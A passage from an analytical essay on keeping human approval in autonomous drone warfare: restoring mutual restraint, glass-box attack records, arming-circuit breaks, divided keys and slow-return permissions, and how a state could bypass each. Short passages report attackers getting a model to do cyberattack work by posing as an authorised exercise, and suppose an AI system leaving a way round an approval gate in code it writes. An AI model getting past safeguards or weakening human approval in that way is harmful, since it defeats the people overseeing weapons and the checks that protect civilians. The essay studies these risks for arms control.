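The threat of a fast switch would not deter some armed groups. A group that hides among civilians and owns few vehicles has little to lose if its enemies' drones start attacking without human approval. Altmann and Sauer expect that extremist groups could build or buy crude autonomous weapons. They also note that escalation between swarms requires both sides to have swarms, so an army fighting such a group would run less risk of such escalation.

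### Whether control comes back

In the model, the loss *c* lasts for the rest of the war, but the two armies might agree to restore human approval. This would make violations more attractive, because the punishment would end sooner. If approval returned 30 days after the rival followed, the threshold would fall from 20 days to about 10. Easy restoration would also make it easier to repair a restraint that ended by mistake, so it helps if false alarms are a greater danger than deliberate violations.

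Restoring human approval can technically be as quick as dropping it, at least for weapons that still have both modes. In 2003, commanders put a human check back on the Patriot missile system in less than two weeks. But they acted unilaterally, because the missiles were killing airmen on their own side, and they did not need to know what Iraq was doing.

Restoring mutual restraint is harder than abandoning it, because each army has to believe that the other has also restored human approval, and inspecting the software could confirm this only briefly. The first army to restore approval would again depend on radio links that its enemy could jam, while the enemy might not have restored approval at all. A government that had discovered its enemy secretly dropping approval would want much stronger evidence than it had accepted before.

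An army could put the approval button back on the screen in a day, but it may also lack qualified people to press it. If it had moved its drone crews to other work, it would need thousands of them back, and good pilots take time to train.

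## Technical locks and records of human control

A technical lock could lengthen preparation time by adding work between the decision to drop human approval and the first attack without it. It could also shorten the detection delay by leaving traces that help outsiders discover the change. The size of both effects depends on who is trying to bypass the lock.

### Who the lock has to stop

An operator with twenty targets on the screen may want to stop approving them one by one, and a password the operator doesn't have is enough to prevent this. A commander can get the password, so a lock against commanders must also require a second person outside the unit. An intruder in the network may send a false order or a false update. A compromised AI system, or one that pursues goals its makers never intended, might change any setting it can reach. The state that owns the weapon may also want to remove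 the lock, and it can give orders to everyone who holds a password and has workshops that could do the work.

Military engineers design mainly against the first four. The Department of Defense's safety guide for unmanned systems calls for designs that do "not allow subversion of an authorized human command or control", and it warns about weapons that take orders from enemy operators or from other autonomous systems. If an authorised commander orders the approval gate removed, a weapon built to this guide should obey, because a lock against the state would subvert an authorised command.

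In November 2025 an AI company disclosed that attackers linked to a state had used its model to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, by presenting the work as part of an authorised defensive exercise. Burak Oktenli, who describes the case in a Modern War Institute article, argues that safeguards inside a model share the model's blind spots. He proposes that a separate mechanism, ideally in hardware that the AI system does not control, decide whether an action is authorised and abort it if authorisation does not arrive in time.

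A drone's recognition software only processes images, so nobody can persuade it to do anything. Oktenli's concern applies better to AI systems that plan missions, assign targets or write code. A system that wrote a software update might leave a way around the approval gate, by mistake or otherwise, and a human reviewer would have to spot it.

An unauthorised change could also set off a false alarm that ends mutual restraint, so a third party that wanted the war to escalate would have a reason to make such a change.

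### The glass box

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on proving that a weapon has no autonomous mode and proposed checking each attack afterwards. Their device is a "glass box", so called because everyone would know its hardware and software. It depends on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021) gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text.

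For a drone that bombs a truck and flies home, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The operator and the commander unlock the console with physical keys that identify them.
2. The console records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. The operator selects the truck and approves the attack. The state keeps the recording of these moments.
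4. A glass box at the console stores a hash of that recording and the time of the approval.
5. A second glass box, on the drone, detects the release of the bomb. It stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
6. The console sends its hash and time stamp to the drone's box, which stores them too.
7. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically and copy the hashes and times from both boxes.
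8. Later they ask the state for its recording of this attack, hash it again and compare the results.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that inspectors wait to check the recording of an attack until it would no longer help the enemy, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. They could choose attacks at random or select suspicious ones, such as those with a reaction too quick for a person. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

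If the hashes match, the state has not altered the recording since the attack. The times show that the approval came before the bomb fell, and the console's hash on the drone shows that the console and drone were in contact. This is good evidence that somebody pressed the button, but not that the person looked at the truck first.

A staged video could also pass the hash check, because the hash only shows whether a record has changed since the console supplied it. Faking thousands of attacks would take a lot of work, but AI-generated video makes it easier. Altmann writes that cheating and countermeasures still need systematic study.

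A state could cheat more simply by leaving some attacks unrecorded. Inspectors who sample from the stored hashes would miss these attacks, so they would have to start from strikes that victims report and look for a matching entry for each. If 5 percent of strikes had no human approval, a random sample of 59 strikes would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one unapproved strike.

Gubrud and Altmann say anyone who stole the database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would show how often each console was used to attack. An enemy might find this useful. Inspectors would too, because outsiders otherwise have almost no way to count attacks per operator. Forty approvals in a minute at one console, for example, would suggest that nobody was considering the targets.

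The weapon works without its glass box, so a force could remove the box in minutes and keep fighting. Inspectors who came every 90 days would notice after 45 days on average, which is no better than Ukraine did with the Molniya. Altmann also allows for remote downloads over a secure channel. If these were daily, the missing entries would show up within a day or two of the removal, although the state could blame a broken server for a while. Detection that fast would be enough to deter a violator under the 20-day threshold in the earlier example.

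Jamming can stop the console's hash from reaching the drone, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own box. For such weapons, Altmann would have the drone send its data to the control station before impact, and the station would store both hashes. If jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, the station has a record of the approval but not of what the drone did next, so the entry would look the same whether the drone hit the approved truck or picked another one. Altmann says the rules for these weapons have yet to be worked out. This is a serious gap, because most of the small strike drones used in Ukraine destroy themselves.

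Inspectors also need to be able to trust the glass box. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that inspectors under the New START nuclear treaty mainly confirmed that their neutron detectors reacted to a test source, and did little or no testing for software tampering. Publishing the glass box's design would help, but someone would still have to verify that the box on a particular drone matches it.

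### Leaving out the recognition computer

Inspectors do better with something physical to examine. Fujimoto and Benz cite two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for AI systems. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests limiting features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight or payload. Outsiders can't observe whether a person approves each attack, but the computer that would replace that person has physical features they could observe.

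Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously, but thinks that finding one proves little. Mittelsteadt is more cautious about small drones, because an ordinary processor may be enough to make them autonomous. He seems to be right, and the lack of a chip becomes weaker evidence as recognition software becomes more efficient.

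An army that gave up this computer would lose a major military advantage, because the computer also guides a drone through jamming after lock-on, which greatly raised success rates in Ukraine. No army at war would do that to reassure its enemy. Negotiators could instead allow chips that can follow a target but are too weak to find one, though they would have to keep revising the limit on chip power.

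By the earlier estimates, a force without the modules would need two to six months longer to prepare than one that had them. A force that kept the modules in storage would need far less time. If fitting one took half an hour, 100 technicians working ten-hour days could convert 10,000 drones in five days. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* makes the general point that crews can swap payloads and software, so an inspection shows only how a weapon is equipped at the time. But in a war the enemy collects wreckage every day, and a new circuit board in it would be hard to miss.

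### A break in the firing circuit

Another option is to keep the recognition computer but cut or filter its connection to the weapon. Mittelsteadt would divide a drone into "quarantine zones", which stay secret and are assumed by inspectors to contain AI, and "verification zones", which inspectors may open. The part that releases the weapon goes in a verification zone. Either no wire connects it to the secret parts, or a short program called a checkpoint filters the instructions they send it. The checkpoint might pass coordinates from a navigation AI but block an order to fire from the same source.

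In a drone that dives into its target, steering is most of the attack, so the lock has to be a break in the circuit that arms the warhead. A small separate receiver could close that circuit only when it gets the operator's code. An intruder or an AI system that took over the main computer could still fly the drone into a tank but could not set off the explosive.

This design also reduces the conflict between inspection and updates. Engineers may retrain the recognition model every week, but they rarely need to change the checkpoint. Inspectors could hash the checkpoint's code once and compare the hash on later visits without seeing the model. A drone might be rigged to report the old hash while running new code, so inspectors would have to read the chip directly.

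The weak point is the time between approval and impact. If the circuit stays closed for the last 60 seconds of flight, it does not prevent the software from switching to a different vehicle.

The parts are cheap and light, though Mittelsteadt warns that routing every instruction through one point may slow the system, and that his zones would probably require new designs. A state could bridge the break with a piece of wire in minutes per drone, or perhaps a week for a large fleet. If the maker had sealed the circuit in resin inside the fuse, the state would need replacement fuses, which might take one to two months. Inspectors would probably notice either change, but investigators examining wreckage often would not, because the circuit sits next to the explosive.

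### Signed updates and divided keys

A weapon can reject any software that lacks a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If two offices each hold half of the key, neither can issue an update alone. This is probably the best protection against intruders. It also stops a commander from loading a version without the approval gate, but not from switching to such a mode if it is already installed.

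Coded locks on American nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, are the obvious comparison. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, after a visiting team found an allied aircraft ready to take off with live American nuclear weapons on board, guarded by one young American sentry with a carbine. The first locks used three- or four-digit codes, sometimes split between two people. Later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass. The armed forces resisted the locks at first, then accepted them partly because they could disperse locked weapons more freely in a crisis.

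These locks stop thieves, allies and disobedient officers from using the weapons without authorization, but they were never meant to stop the president. Some later models let one transmission unlock a group of weapons. A force can also keep a lock but make it useless. The code at American missile silos was reportedly set to eight zeros for years, although the Air Force has denied it.

Divided keys would therefore delay a state by hours or days if its own officials held every part. The delay could be longer if another country held a key. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,650 nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the codes. Time reported that senior Russian officers, who had a reason to make the danger look close, expected Ukraine to need six months to a year to break them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* cites Western analysts' estimate of 12 to 18 months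 for full control, and the Belfer Center says only that Ukraine could have developed what it lacked "in a relatively short time". Ukraine gave up the warheads, so these estimates were never tested.

Even the shortest of these estimates would be a long delay for a drone, but the comparison overstates how long a lock would delay one. An army can replace a drone's locked control board more easily than Ukraine could have replaced a warhead, so a key held abroad might delay a maker of cheap drones by a few weeks at most.

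A technical lock would hold longer on an expensive imported weapon. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that the United States had altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire longer-range missiles, even ones bought elsewhere. The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* put the number delivered or promised at 38. Ukraine needed the launchers and had little choice but to accept the change. An analyst quoted by DW said the United States could reverse it if it wished, so the lock restrained only Ukraine.

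Urgent updates take longer to reach a force when two offices have to sign each one. Engineers could reduce the wait by requiring both signatures only for changes to the approval gate and one for updates to recognition models. Outsiders would not see officials sign a new version, but they might find a replaced circuit board in wreckage.

### Permissions that return slowly

Oktenli's other proposal, in his Modern War Institute article on permission states, is the rule that a weapon should lose permission to attack at once but regain it slowly. He sets out four requirements:

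1. For each action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking, designers state in advance what evidence it requires.
2. Permission ends immediately when required evidence fails, and returns only after the evidence has stayed good for some time or an operator confirms.
3. A restored permission applies only to the evidence that earned it. If the target track or the software version changes, it lapses.
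4. Testers attack the rule itself, for example with pulses of jamming, and watch when permissions come and go.

The length of the wait would depend on the weapon. A gun defending against a barrage needs a much shorter wait than a drone circling near civilians.

A long wait lets an enemy prevent attacks with brief, repeated jamming, a drawback that Oktenli does not discuss. If a weapon needs 20 seconds of good evidence before it may attack again, an enemy who jams for 2 seconds out of every 15 can keep it from ever attacking. With a 5-second wait, the weapon could attack for 8 seconds out of every 15 under the same jamming. The force has to accept either more missed attacks or more attacks on poor evidence.

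The rule protects against accidents and enemy manipulation, and it would reduce unapproved attacks by a force that still wanted humans to approve them. It would hardly delay a force that didn't, because that force could change 20 seconds to zero by editing a configuration file. An enemy that jams in pulses might notice that drones had begun to attack sooner after each pulse, but only after many observations.

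The delays below are estimates for a state that has decided to remove the lock.

| Lock | Delay added | Military cost | Would outsiders see its removal? | Needs a link in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass box | Minutes | Low, but reveals attack tempo | Yes, at the next visit or download | Yes, for the weapon's part of the record |
| No recognition computer | About a week with parts in stock, otherwise two to six months | Very high | Yes, in wreckage | No |
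| Break in the arming circuit | A week, or one to two months if sealed | Low until the link fails | Inspectors probably, others seldom | Yes |
| Divided keys within one state | Hours to days | Slower updates | No | No |
| Key held abroad | Weeks for cheap drones, months for complex weapons | Dependence on another state | Perhaps, in wreckage | No |
| Slow return of permissions | Minutes | Missed attacks | Rarely | Only if the rule requires the operator |

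### Whether jamming rules out these locks

A soldier might object that if a lock needs a radio link, the enemy can disable the weapon by jamming the link. Designers have to decide what the lock does when the link fails. If it opens, jamming lets the weapon fire without human approval. If it stays shut, the enemy can stay safe by jamming continuously, a danger that Oktenli calls "sanctuary".

He proposes planning a reduced mode before the mission. A jammed weapon could lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, observe and relay what it sees. He would also let it attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agreed. This exception would make the weapon more useful, but it would remove the need for human approval of each target during jamming, which is when a force most wants to drop that requirement.

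The objection is strong for long-range drones under heavy jamming, where even an autonomous drone that usually misses can be the better weapon. A force in that position would bridge the arming circuit. The objection is much weaker for drones on fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect. These drones could carry both glass boxes and an arming lock with little loss, as long as the cable held.

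The US Navy successfully raised a similar objection for decades. Because communication with submerged submarines is unreliable, it did without coded locks on their nuclear missiles long after other weapons had them. Instead, it relied on several keys and the participation of much of the crew. A drone has no crew on board, so people can provide this kind of check only before launch, when nobody can yet approve the particular target.

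In peacetime the links work, so a lock that depends on them is little burden. States could agree to keep such locks until fighting starts. This would not help soldiers in a war already under way, but it could give some warning of a surprise attack. A force that removed its glass boxes or bridged its arming circuits before fighting started could not cite jamming as the reason.
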